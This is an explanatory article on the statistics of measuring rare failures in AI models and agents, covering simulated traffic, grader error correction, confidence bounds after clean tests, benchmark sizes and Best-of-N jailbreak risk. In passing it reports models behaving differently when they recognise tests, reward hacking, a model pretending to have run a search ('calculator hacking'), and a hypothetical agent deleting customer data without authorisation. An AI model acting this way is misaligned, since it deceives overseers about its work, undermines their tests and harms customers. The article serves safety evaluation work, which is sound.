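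Replaying the clerical agent's tasks on live accounts could delete real data. Williams and colleagues avoid this problem by having a second language model imitate the tools, answering each of the agent's commands as the real system plausibly would have. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. They gave the imitating model the original record of the task, a copy of the code from that time, past examples of tool responses, and read-only access to network services. Another model then had to pick the real run from a pair of one real and one simulated. It chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the imitating model lacked these aids and 49.5% when it had them, where guessing would give 50%. Simulating the clerical agent's work would require a similar copy of each customer's folders and permissions.

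Sample size limits how rare a failure the method can measure. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages and calls the method a complement to stress tests. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Results were mixed on how closely the predicted rates matched later traffic.

### When the model can tell it is a test

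Even when a prompt is representative, a model that recognises it as a test may behave differently than it would in real use. Williams and colleagues collected GPT-5.2's responses from real traffic, simulated traffic and traditional evaluations, including tests of scheming, coding and mathematics. They then used separate GPT-5.2 calls to classify each exchange as real use or a test.

| Source of the exchange | Classified as a test |
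|---|---|
| Traditional evaluations | 98.9–100% |
| Real traffic | 5.38% |
| Simulated traffic | 5.12% |

The classifier's reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions. Most of its mistakes on real traffic involved users trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so Williams and colleagues also looked for reasoning about oversight in GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the working it writes before a reply. A monitor found such reasoning in 0.12% of real exchanges and 0.076% of simulated ones, but in 62% of the scheming tests and 76% of the tests for reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task).

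An extreme, invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model never fails when it recognises a test and fails once in 10,000 trials when it doesn't. If it recognises 99% of the test items, the measured failure rate is 1 in a million. In real traffic, where it suspects a test about 5% of the time, the rate is about 95 in a million. A clean result on a recognisable test is therefore weak evidence about failures in real use, however many items the test contains. In the simulation, the same model would fail at almost exactly its real rate, because it would suspect a test about as often as in real traffic.

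The match between 5.12% and 5.38% removes one reason to distrust a rate from a simulation, but both figures are averages over hundreds of thousands of exchanges. A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 depends on a handful of them, and the model could treat those few as suspicious without noticeably changing the average. The simulated traffic also came from GPT-5.2 continuing conversations from its own deployment, whereas a new model continuing an older model's conversations might detect that the earlier replies differ in style from its own.

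### What a small grading error does to a small rate

The grader has its own error rates. Its sensitivity, or recall, is the share of real failures it flags. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless outputs it flags, and its specificity is one minus that rate. Suppose the agent's true failure rate is 1 in 100,000 tasks, and a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 checks 10 million tasks.

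| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised deletion | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless task | 1,000 | 9,998,900 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | 1,090 | 9,998,910 | 10,000,000 |

About 92% of the flags are false, and the share of tasks flagged is 11 times the true failure rate. The missed failures have little effect on that share. Catching all 100 failures would raise the number of flags from 1,090 to 1,100, while halving the false positive rate would remove 500.

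*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect at Pinterest, where a language model labels samples of what users see. If 0.1% of views break a policy, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flags false. The team therefore tunes the grader's instructions mainly to reduce false positives, subject to a minimum recall. They also find that false positives are usually close to the policy line, so the position of the cut-off directly affects the grader's error rate.

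A grader's false positive rate can't be much higher than the share of outputs it flags, which gives a rough check on any published figure. OpenAI's grader flagged extremism in 4.6 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, so it wrongly flags fewer than about 5 in every 100,000 harmless replies. This doesn't show how many of those 4.6 were actually extremist. Comparing the simulation with later traffic doesn't show it either, because the same grader scores both and may make the same mistakes in each.

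### Correcting for the grader

An evaluator who knows the grader's error rates can work backwards from the flags. The standard formula comes from Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate).

In the example, the share flagged is 10.9 per 100,000 and the false positive rate is 10 per 100,000. The difference, 0.9 per 100,000, divided by roughly 0.9 gives the correct answer of 1 per 100,000. But the formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in either changes the result a lot. If the false positive rate is really 10.9 per 100,000 instead of 10, the corrected failure rate is zero.

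Suppose people check the grader on 100,000 tasks known to be harmless and find 10 false flags. The best estimate of the false positive rate is 10 per 100,000, with a 95% interval from about 4.8 to 18.4. Putting the lower end into the formula gives a failure rate of 6.8 per 100,000. The upper end gives a negative number, which an evaluator would report as zero. The company therefore can't tell an agent that never deletes data from one that deletes it at nearly seven times the true rate.

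Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the grader's error rates. Write θ for the true failure rate, a for the share flagged among n outputs, f for the false positive rate measured on m₀ harmless outputs, and r for the sensitivity measured on m₁ real failures. In these terms, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

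[a(1 − a)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r + (1 − f) − 1)².

When failures are rare, θ² is so small that the sensitivity term is negligible. With the figures above and 100 known failures, the false-positive term is about 90 times the term for the number of flags and 11,000 times the sensitivity term, so nearly all the checking should go into harmless outputs. People would need to check roughly five million of them to distinguish the corrected rate from zero, even ignoring chance variation in the flags. A random sample of that size would contain about 50 real deletions, so they could count those instead.

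The correction works much better for common failures. Lee and colleagues show that about 200 checked examples can narrow the interval to less than ten percentage points when a mediocre grader passes 30% of answers. But even for common events, the corrected result may be inconclusive. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports a corrected difference between two experimental conditions with an interval that included zero, and concludes that the correction "cannot support a headline". *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against applying the formula indiscriminately, because the variance grows as the square of 1/(sensitivity − false positive rate). With a sensitivity of 30% and a false positive rate of 20%, any error in the share flagged becomes ten times larger.

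Reports should therefore give the corrected rate alongside the raw one. Dobi and colleagues publish the uncorrected rate and apply the formula once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the deletion example, it is 92% of the measured rate. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of a job, first counts the violations that a program can verify and uses a model as judge only for the remaining runs. It presents the verified count as a lower bound and the corrected figure as a sensitivity analysis. The clerical agent's company could likewise have a program compare each delete command with the folders that the customer approved, and use a judge only where the customer's instructions were ambiguous.

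### Ten thousand samples and one flag

Repeated sampling makes a false flag more likely. If an evaluator draws 10,000 harmless outputs and the grader wrongly flags 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. At the true failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance that the grader catches at least one real failure in 10,000 samples is about 9%. A single flag is therefore usually a grader error, and an evaluator should not conclude from it alone that the model can be made to fail.

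*A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem in research on jailbreaks. One attack, Best-of-N, randomly varies a prompt and makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate according to the automated grader but the lowest after correction for false flags. The paper recommends collecting several flagged outputs per request before calling the attack a success. This helps if the false flags are independent, but a grader that misreads a request may do so every time.

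The same audit collected 6,642 human labels on outputs that one grader had flagged as harmful. Only 1,437 of those labels, about 22%, rated the output harmful. (The paper swaps the two percentages, but its description of the scores agrees with the counts.) On balanced sets of harmful and harmless outputs, four other graders did little better than chance on average. Using a panel of graders did not solve the problem, because on some requests the graders agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer.

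These results make graders look less accurate than they are across all outputs, because every output in the audit had already fooled or convinced one grader. This left out the easy refusals, which make up most of what a grader has to judge. A grader could score near 50% on this set and still have a low false positive rate on all outputs. But difficult cases determine a rare-failure rate, and the audit found that accuracy on them changed with the model, the attack and the type of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) likewise found model graders poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at recognising violence. Lee and colleagues show that their correction stays unbiased when the mix of outputs changes, provided the grader's error rates stay the same. An evaluator should therefore measure those rates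 on the same kind of outputs as the test, not copy them from the grader's documentation.

A published "false positive rate" may be a share of all responses rather than of the harmless ones. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) checked its grader against human judgments on 270 responses and reports a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%, both as shares of all 270. Reconstructing the counts from the paper's precision and agreement gives about 10 false flags among 75 harmless responses and 26 misses among 195 harmful ones, so the grader was wrong about 13% of the time in each group. The paper treats its failure rates as lower bounds because misses outnumbered false flags, which is reasonable for a set in which most responses were harmful. On ordinary traffic, where almost all responses are harmless, the same grader would greatly overstate the failure rate.

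### Choosing a grader

Most graders produce a score, and the evaluator chooses the threshold above which an output is flagged. A ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the probability that the grader gives a random failure a higher score than a random harmless output. AUROC is a common summary of grader quality, but it gives equal weight to every false positive rate from 0 to 100%, so rates below 1 in 10,000 can add at most 0.0001 to the area.

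For example, take two hypothetical graders, A and B. Grader A scores 90% of failures above nearly all harmless outputs and scores the other 10% at random. Grader B scores every failure just below the top 1% of harmless outputs.

| | AUROC | Recall at a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 0.95 | 90% |
| Grader B | 0.99 | 0% |

Grader B has the better AUROC, but it would have to flag more than 100,000 of the 10 million tasks to catch any failures. Recall at a fixed low false positive rate shows this problem. The evaluator can set that rate based on how many flags people have time to review.

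Youden's J, which is sensitivity minus the false positive rate, has a similar weakness. It is the same calculation as Peirce's measure, on which the clerical agent's monitor scored about 0.90 despite 1,000 false alarms for nine catches. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* cites work that recommends J for choosing graders because it doesn't depend on how common failures are, but that is a drawback when failures are rare.

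Measuring recall at a very low false positive rate takes a large validation set. *Grading the Grader* (2026), which studied data-analysis tasks rather than safety, found no false positives among 81 negative cases with any version of its grader. That result is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 3.7%, which would mean 370,000 false flags in 10 million tasks. It also couldn't distinguish usable versions from poor ones, since recall ranged from 26% to 97% depending on how the grader extracted and compared answers.

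### What human review repairs

People can check 1,090 flags in about a week. If they wrongly confirm 1% of the false ones, they report 10 false deletions alongside the 90 real ones, which is tolerable. If they read all 10 million logs with the same error rate, they would produce about 100,000 false reports. Review works because the grader has already removed almost all the harmless tasks.

But reviewers who see only the flags can't find what the grader missed. In the audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, for example, people labelled only flagged outputs, so its corrections could only lower the attacks' success rates. In the deletion example, the 10 missed failures lie among almost 10 million unflagged tasks, so a random check of 10,000 would have about a 1% chance of including any of them. The company can instead plant known deletions in the logs and count how many the grader catches. The resulting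 estimate of sensitivity will probably be too high, because people tend to plant the failures they have already thought of.

Sensitivity can be very low in practice. *Catching One in Five* (2026) measured a recall of about 0.2 for a model judging agents that handle customers' transactions over several turns. With that recall, reviewers would confirm about 20 of the 100 deletions, and the company would report a fifth of the true rate. In one of the study's systems, the judge flagged nothing, and the Rogan-Gladen formula can't estimate the true rate without any flags. The study also cautions that its recall is measured per pattern of failure, while the formula needs recall per turn, so its corrected rates for other cases are only rough illustrations.

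## Reading a test with few or no failures

Suppose the company finds no unauthorised deletions in its 300,000 test tasks, and people have checked the logs thoroughly enough to trust the count. An agent that made ten such deletions a month would still pass this test about three times in four, so the company needs to work out how high the true failure rate could be.

### The upper bound after a clean test

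The chance of no failures in N independent trials, (1 − p)^N, falls as the failure rate p rises. The 95% upper confidence bound is the rate at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/N.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces it to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in a medical journal. For 300,000 clean tasks, the upper bound is 1 in 100,000. At 10 million tasks a month, the clean test is therefore compatible with anywhere from zero to about 100 deletions a month.

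The 95% confidence level means that if the true rate were above 1 in 100,000, fewer than 5% of tests this size would have no failures. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound. Calculating that probability would require an assumption about which rates were likely before the test. At 99% confidence, the bound rises to 4.6/N, or about 154 deletions a month.

The same formula gives the number of tasks needed to test whether an agent meets a target. To show at 95% confidence that the agent deletes data at most once a month, the company would need 30 million tasks without a deletion, as many as all its customers run in three months. An agent that exactly met the target would nearly always fail this test, because it would average three deletions in 30 million tasks. An agent would need a deletion rate about 28 times lower than the target to have a 90% chance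 of passing.

If the grader catches only a share r of failures, a test with no flags gives a weaker upper bound on the failure rate, 3/(Nr) instead of 3/N. If r is 0.2, like the recall of the judge in *Catching One in Five*, the company could rule out only rates above about 500 deletions a month.

### One failure, or three

When a test produces some failures, the standard exact method is the Clopper-Pearson interval. For K failures in N trials, its upper end is the rate at which K or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance, and its lower end is the rate at which K or more would have a 2.5% chance. The simpler normal approximation takes the observed count plus or minus 1.96 times its square root. The table converts both intervals into deletions a month.

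| Failures in 300,000 tasks | Best estimate per month | Exact 95% interval | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 123 | 0 to 0 |
| 1 | 33 | 0.8 to 186 | −32 to 99 |
| 3 | 100 | 21 to 292 | −13 to 213 |
| 10 | 333 | 160 to 613 | 127 to 540 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 675 to 1,428 | 642 to 1,358 |

The upper limit for zero failures is 123 here instead of 100 because a two-sided interval leaves 2.5% on each side, which turns 3/N into 3.7/N.

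When a test has no failures, the normal approximation gives a confidence interval of zero width, as if the failure rate were known to be exactly zero. With one or three failures, the interval includes negative rates and its upper limit is far too low. These errors occur because the approximation assumes a symmetrical spread of possible counts and estimates the width of that spread from the observed count. Small counts have a lopsided spread because they can't fall below zero. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report on autonomous vehicles, Kalra and Paddock (2016) use the approximation only when they expect more than 30 failures.

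Other approximations work better when the count is zero. In a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, Navaie found none that cited independent verification of its central claim, and used the Wilson interval to put the upper limit on the proportion that do at 27.8%. The exact two-sided limit is 30.8%.

The table also shows that a test with one failure differs little from a test with none. A single deletion proves that the rate is above zero, but the upper limit rises only from 123 to 186 a month. A company that would release the agent after no deletions but cancel it after one is reacting mostly to luck, unless the deletion reveals something about its cause.

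A failure may well reveal its cause, which the company will then want to fix. Suppose the agent deletes data on task 200,000, engineers repair the fault, and the remaining 100,000 tasks run without failure. The repaired agent's record is zero failures in 100,000 tasks, which gives a bound of 300 deletions a month. The earlier tasks count towards its record only if the repair changed nothing else. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that a bad fix can increase unreliability without limit, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be a long run without failures.

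### What a prior adds

To say how probable different failure rates are, an evaluator needs a prior, a distribution describing beliefs about the rate before the test. A uniform prior treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Jeffreys' prior, another common default, puts more weight near 0 and near 100%. Updating the prior with the test result gives a posterior distribution. After K failures in N trials, the posterior mean is (K + 1)/(N + 2) under the uniform prior and (K + ½)/(N + 1) under Jeffreys'.

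| After 300,000 clean tasks | Uniform prior | Jeffreys' prior |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 3.3 in a million (33 deletions a month) | 1.7 in a million (17 a month) |
| Rate with a 95% probability of being higher than the true one | 10 in a million (100 a month) | 6.4 in a million (64 a month) |
| Chance that the next 10 million tasks include no deletion | 2.9% | 17% |

The uniform prior in effect adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary success, and Jeffreys' adds half of each. The choice would hardly matter with 100 real failures, but with none, the imaginary failure is the whole numerator, so the difference between 33 and 17 deletions a month comes entirely from the prior. Williams and colleagues use Jeffreys' version to keep forecasts above zero for types of failure they never observed, which is a sensible convention but adds no information about those types.

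An evaluator could start from a more optimistic prior, based on experience with similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini show how much such a prior has to contribute. In their example, a program must have a median time to failure of a million hours, and it has run for 1,000 hours without failing. Before the test, an observer with one such prior gave the program a 45.8% chance of surviving a million hours. The test raised this to 50%, which meets the requirement. Other priors that lead to the same conclusion start even closer to 50%.

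For the clerical agent, 300,000 tasks without a failure practically rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for anyone who did not start out almost certain of it. They barely affect the choice between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100 million, because an agent with either rate would nearly always pass. Someone who believes the lower rate must have another reason, such as the company's good record with earlier products. That evidence is usually weak too. If all four of the company's previous agents met their targets, and there is no other evidence, Littlewood and Strigini's formula of (n + 1)/(n + 2) gives the fifth a 5 in 6 chance of meeting its target.

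### When 300,000 tasks count as fewer

Suppose the 300,000 tasks came from 3,000 customer accounts, with 100 from each. Tasks in the same account share folders, naming habits and instructions. If the agent has handled 99 tasks in an account safely, it will probably handle the hundredth safely too, so the hundredth adds little information.

The usual correction is to divide N by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same cluster. The result is the effective sample size. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 5.95, so the 300,000 tasks are equivalent to about 50,000 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 100 to nearly 600 deletions a month. If ρ is 1, every task in an account has the same outcome, so the company has in effect tested 3,000 accounts and can conclude only that fewer than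 about 1 in 1,000 accounts will trigger the failure.

Kaur calls this use of the design effect a heuristic and recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each cluster its own failure rate. For the same accounts and correlation, that model gives a bound of about 280 deletions a month. Both methods show that clustering weakens a clean result, but they differ by a factor of two on how much.

Kaur also asks evaluators to report ρ, either as an estimate from the test or as an upper bound. Evaluators can't estimate it from a test with no failures, because there is no clustering to measure. The company could instead measure clustering among near misses, or among more common failures such as archiving the wrong version of a file, and assume that deletions cluster similarly.

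Repeated replies to the same prompt also form clusters. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. Anthropic tested 328 prompts with five replies each and reported four cases in which the model's response was worse than a standard refusal. Four out of 328 prompts gives an exact interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. The rate per reply is unknown because Anthropic reported the number of affected prompts, not affected replies. For one prompt, the model misbehaved in about half of its replies, which suggests strong clustering.

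### How far a clean result can move belief

A test with no failures is strong evidence against a failure rate only if that rate would probably have produced failures. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that an agent never deletes data and that it does so once in a million tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks is certain to be clean under the first hypothesis and has a (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or 0.99, probability of being clean under the second. Dividing the second probability by the first gives a likelihood ratio of 0.99. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds, so the evaluator's belief in the one-in-a-million rate falls from 50% to 49.75%. After 300,000 clean tasks, the ratio is 0.74 and the belief falls to 43%.

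Kaur defines a testing budget's evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result within that budget can shift the odds between two failure rates. If the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one, shifting the odds tenfold towards the acceptable rate takes 458 trials without a failure when the unacceptable rate is 1 in 100, and 460,514 when it is 1 in 100,000. Rescoring or reformatting the results can't raise the ceiling.

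The size of the shift the company needs depends on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe agent would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the company should release the agent only after the odds have shifted a hundredfold. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, this takes 921,028 clean tasks.

Kaur also argues that some failures are too rare for any feasible benchmark to provide much evidence about them. With at most 100,000 trials, a clean result can't even halve the odds for rates below about 1.4 in 100,000. The arithmetic is right, but the maximum of 100,000 trials is an assumption. With the company's 300,000 tasks, the limit would be about 0.5 in 100,000. There will always be a limit, but it depends on how many trials someone will pay for.

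When failures are rare, a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean test. If an evaluator is comparing a deletion rate of 1 in a million with a rate half that, seeing no deletions in 300,000 tasks multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.86, while seeing one multiplies them by 1.72. The reverse is true when failures are common. Kaur calculates that at a rate of 1 in 100, a clean run of 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single failure. But an evaluator who expected about five failures would also find it reassuring to see only one.

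One trial of a stress test can change the estimated odds that a model is unsafe much more than an ordinary prompt can. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign of attacks has a 90% chance of breaking an unsafe model and a 10% chance of breaking an acceptable one. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold, as they would after about 4,400 clean prompts at a rate of 1 in 1,000. The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it includes hundreds of prompts, because the attacker adapts each prompt to the last reply. The figures are invented. Real ones are hard to get because an evaluator would have to run the campaign against some models already known to be unsafe and others known to be acceptable, and Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report such results.

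### Eight safety benchmarks

Kaur applied these calculations to eight evaluation suites, the largest with 2,100 items. The table covers the five whose sizes the paper gives, and some entries are calculated from the paper's formulas. The last three columns show how often a model with the stated failure rate would pass with no failures.

| Suite | Items | 95% upper bound after a clean run | Clean run at 1 in 100 | Clean run at 1 in 1,000 | Clean run at 1 in 10,000 |
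|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1 in 84 | 8.1% | 77.9% | 97.5% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 1 in 105 | 4.3% | 73.1% | 96.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 1 in 134 | 1.8% | 67.0% | 96.1% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 1 in 174 | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 1 in 701 | practically nil | 12.2% | 81.1% |

Seven of the eight suites are large enough to detect a failure rate of 1 in 100 at the usual 5% standard, and none is large enough for 1 in 1,000. Comparing two models is harder, because an evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. With AdvBench, the chance is 22.6%.

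Kaur calculated the audit's figures from sample sizes and did not run any models. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless and test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz, so even a perfect score on either would not bound how often a model gives harmful answers. For the other suites, the upper bound is the most useful column, because a developer could easily print it beside any result with no failures. Few developers give readers enough information to calculate it themselves. In a preliminary review of nine public documents on leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of both failures and trials.

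### A threshold for failures nobody defined

The rule of three assumes that the evaluator knows what to look for. Williams and colleagues worked out a corresponding limit for new kinds of misbehaviour, which an automated audit must detect before they can be counted. Before examining GPT-5.4's traffic, they predicted that it would contain no new kind of misbehaviour occurring above a certain rate. They then searched about 700,000 items sampled from real use.

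The calculation rests on two assumptions: that the audit will notice any new kind that appears at least 10 times in the sample, and that there are at most 10 new kinds. To keep the overall chance of missing one at 5%, they allow each kind a 0.5% chance. The threshold is the rate θ at which a kind would appear fewer than 10 times with probability 0.5%:

P(fewer than 10 occurrences in 700,000 items at rate θ) = 0.005.

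The solution is an expected count of 20, which gives 20/700,000, or 2.86 in 100,000. The rule of three would give 3/700,000, or 0.43 in 100,000, almost seven times lower. Changing one requirement at a time shows where the gap comes from.

| Occurrences needed | Allowed chance of missing a given kind | Expected count | Threshold per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3.0 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 5.3 | 0.76 |
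| 10 | 5% | 15.7 | 2.24 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 20.0 | 2.86 |

Most of the gap comes from requiring 10 occurrences instead of one. Requiring 10 is reasonable because a single odd reply among 700,000 is easy to overlook or dismiss. The allowance for 10 kinds of failure matters less, but it also applies to known failures. If the company tests for 10 kinds of failure and finds none, a bound that holds for all of them at once is 5.3/N.

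The audit found no new kind of failure in GPT-5.4's traffic, but the strength of that result depends on the assumption that the audit never misses a kind with 10 occurrences. The evidence for this assumption is limited. In a retrospective test, the audit detected "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, but Williams and colleagues describe this as a single, relatively common behaviour. If the audit reliably noticed only kinds with 100 occurrences, the threshold would rise from 2.86 to about 18 in 100,000. Even at the lower threshold, a service that sends a billion replies a day could produce a new kind of failure more than 28,000 times a day without crossing it.

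### The same limit in software and driving

Engineers encountered these limits with aircraft software decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini examine aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. They show that, for an observer with no useful prior knowledge, a program that has run for t hours without failing has an even chance of running for another t hours. An even chance of a billion hours without failure therefore requires a billion hours of testing without failure, which would take more than 100,000 years on one machine. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met the target would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years of flying, so the target is not excessive.

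Finding and fixing faults still requires testing for much longer than the mean time to failure it achieves. In the records of one command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that testing had taken 22 times as long as the mean time to failure when that mean reached 289, and 70 times as long when it reached 1,054. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less.

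*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), by the same two authors, notes that faster, cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible. The main doubts were now whether the simulation was faithful and whether the program that judged its results was correct. The paper also explains that the 1993 paper set no fixed limit on how low a failure probability can be demonstrated, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. The 1993 paper had commonly been read as setting that limit at about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000.

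American drivers have about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. This distance follows from the rule of three. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover it. Measuring the same death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take that fleet 400 years.

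*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo all estimated the miles needed using the normal approximation, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The objection does not affect either of these figures, because the 275 million miles come from the exact formula for zero failures, and 96 deaths are enough for the approximation to work.

Real fleets have since grown far beyond 100 cars. According to the IIHS, an American road-safety institute, one company reported about 39 million automated miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024. At that pace, 275 million miles would take about seven years. But a company that collects the miles by carrying passengers gets its evidence after release, when the people in and around the cars already bear the risk.

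### Use has to resemble the test

All these bounds assume that the system behaves in use as it did in the test, and this is the assumption that most often fails. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability differs between users, and that in 1993 nobody could calculate its reliability in one setting from tests in another. The assumption also fails if an AI system recognises tests and acts differently in them.

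A small gap in a test's coverage can matter more than the statistical calculation. Suppose 1% of customers' tasks involve shared folders, and the company's test included none. The results can't rule out that the agent fails on all of those tasks, so the overall failure rate could be as high as 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 100,000. If the agent actually deletes data on one in 1,000 of them, it will do so 100 times a month. Running another three million tasks without shared folders would lower the calculated bound to about 9 deletions a month, but the actual number would still be 100.

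Prompts in public benchmarks differ widely from real queries. Kaur measured how similar in meaning the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench are to 9,089 real chatbot queries. The benchmark prompts scored 0.19 with each other and 0.055 with the real queries. Kaur notes that the benchmark prompts may still resemble real attacks, of which no large public collection exists.

Even a test built from real traffic can misestimate a failure rate by more than its sample size would suggest. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4 and later measured 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which a larger sample from the same simulation would not have corrected.

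## Measuring the riskiest inputs and the risk of a whole deployment

Jones and colleagues use the elicitation probability of each input to distinguish an agent that is very dangerous on a few tasks from one that is slightly dangerous on all of them. The elicitation probability of an input x, written p(x), is the chance that an output sampled for x is a failure. Angell and colleagues call this query risk.

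The direct way to estimate p(x) is to run the system on x many times and take the share of runs that fail. When p(x) is very small, this takes so many runs that we need a more efficient method.

### Three measures of a deployment

Suppose a deployment consists of n inputs with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ. Jones and colleagues define three measures of its risk.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
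|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | the largest of p₁, …, pₙ | How often does the most dangerous input cause a failure? |
| Behaviour frequency | the share of inputs with p(x) above a threshold τ | How common are inputs that cause the failure routinely? |
| Aggregate risk | 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) | If each input runs once, how likely is at least one failure? |

The evaluator chooses τ. With τ at 50%, for example, the behaviour frequency counts only inputs that fail more often than not.

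Two invented systems show how the measures differ. Both have an overall failure rate of 9 in a million. In system A, 1 input in 100,000 fails 90% of the time and the rest never fail. In system B, every input fails 9 times in a million.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 9 in a million | 9 in a million |
| Aggregate risk over 100,000 independent inputs | 59% | 59% |
| Worst-query risk over the same inputs | 90% if they include a dangerous input (a 63% chance), otherwise zero | 9 in a million |
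| Behaviour frequency above 50% | 1 in 100,000 | zero |

The aggregate risks match because a random input, run once, has the same 9-in-a-million chance of causing a failure in either system. The chance of at least one failure in 100,000 such trials is therefore 1 − (1 − 0.000009)^100,000, or about 59%, for both. For system A, this is an average over the possible sets of 100,000 inputs. A set has a 37% chance of containing no dangerous input, in which case the aggregate risk is zero. It has another 37% chance of containing exactly one, which makes the risk 90%, and with two or more the risk is at least 99%.

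When inputs are independent and each runs once, aggregate risk therefore gives no information beyond the failure rate and the exposure. The other two measures add information about whether there are particular dangerous inputs to repair.

### When someone repeats an input

The two systems carry different risks when users run the same input many times. Suppose a user picks one input at random and runs it 1,000 times. In system A, the user has a 1 in 100,000 chance of picking a dangerous input, and every other input is safe however often it runs. The chance of at least one failure is therefore 0.001%. In system B, that chance is 1 − (1 − 0.000009)^1,000, or about 0.9%, which is about 900 times as high.

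If 100 users each do this with a different random input, the total is again 100,000 runs. The chance of at least one failure is now 0.1% for system A and still 59% for system B. The expected number of failures is 0.9 in both cases, but system A's failures would occur about 900 at a time.

The comparison reverses if an attacker already knows a dangerous input for system A. That attacker succeeds against system A on the first attempt 90% of the time. Against system B, no input works better than any other, and the attacker needs about 77,000 attempts for a 50% chance of success.

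Real attackers often change the wording between attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, define an attempt as a new adversarial prompt, the model's reply and the grader's verdict. If each attempt on a given harmful request succeeds with probability θ, the expected share of requests on which an attacker succeeds within N attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − θ)^N over the requests. This share depends on how θ varies between requests as well as on its mean.

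Feng and colleagues assume that θ follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. For large N, the share of requests broken is then approximately

1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A larger α makes the share of unbroken requests shrink faster. For example, the mean of θ is 9.1% both when α = 0.4 and β = 4 and when α = 0.1 and β = 1. After 1,000 attempts per request, the attacker has broken about 89% of requests in the first case and 52% in the second.

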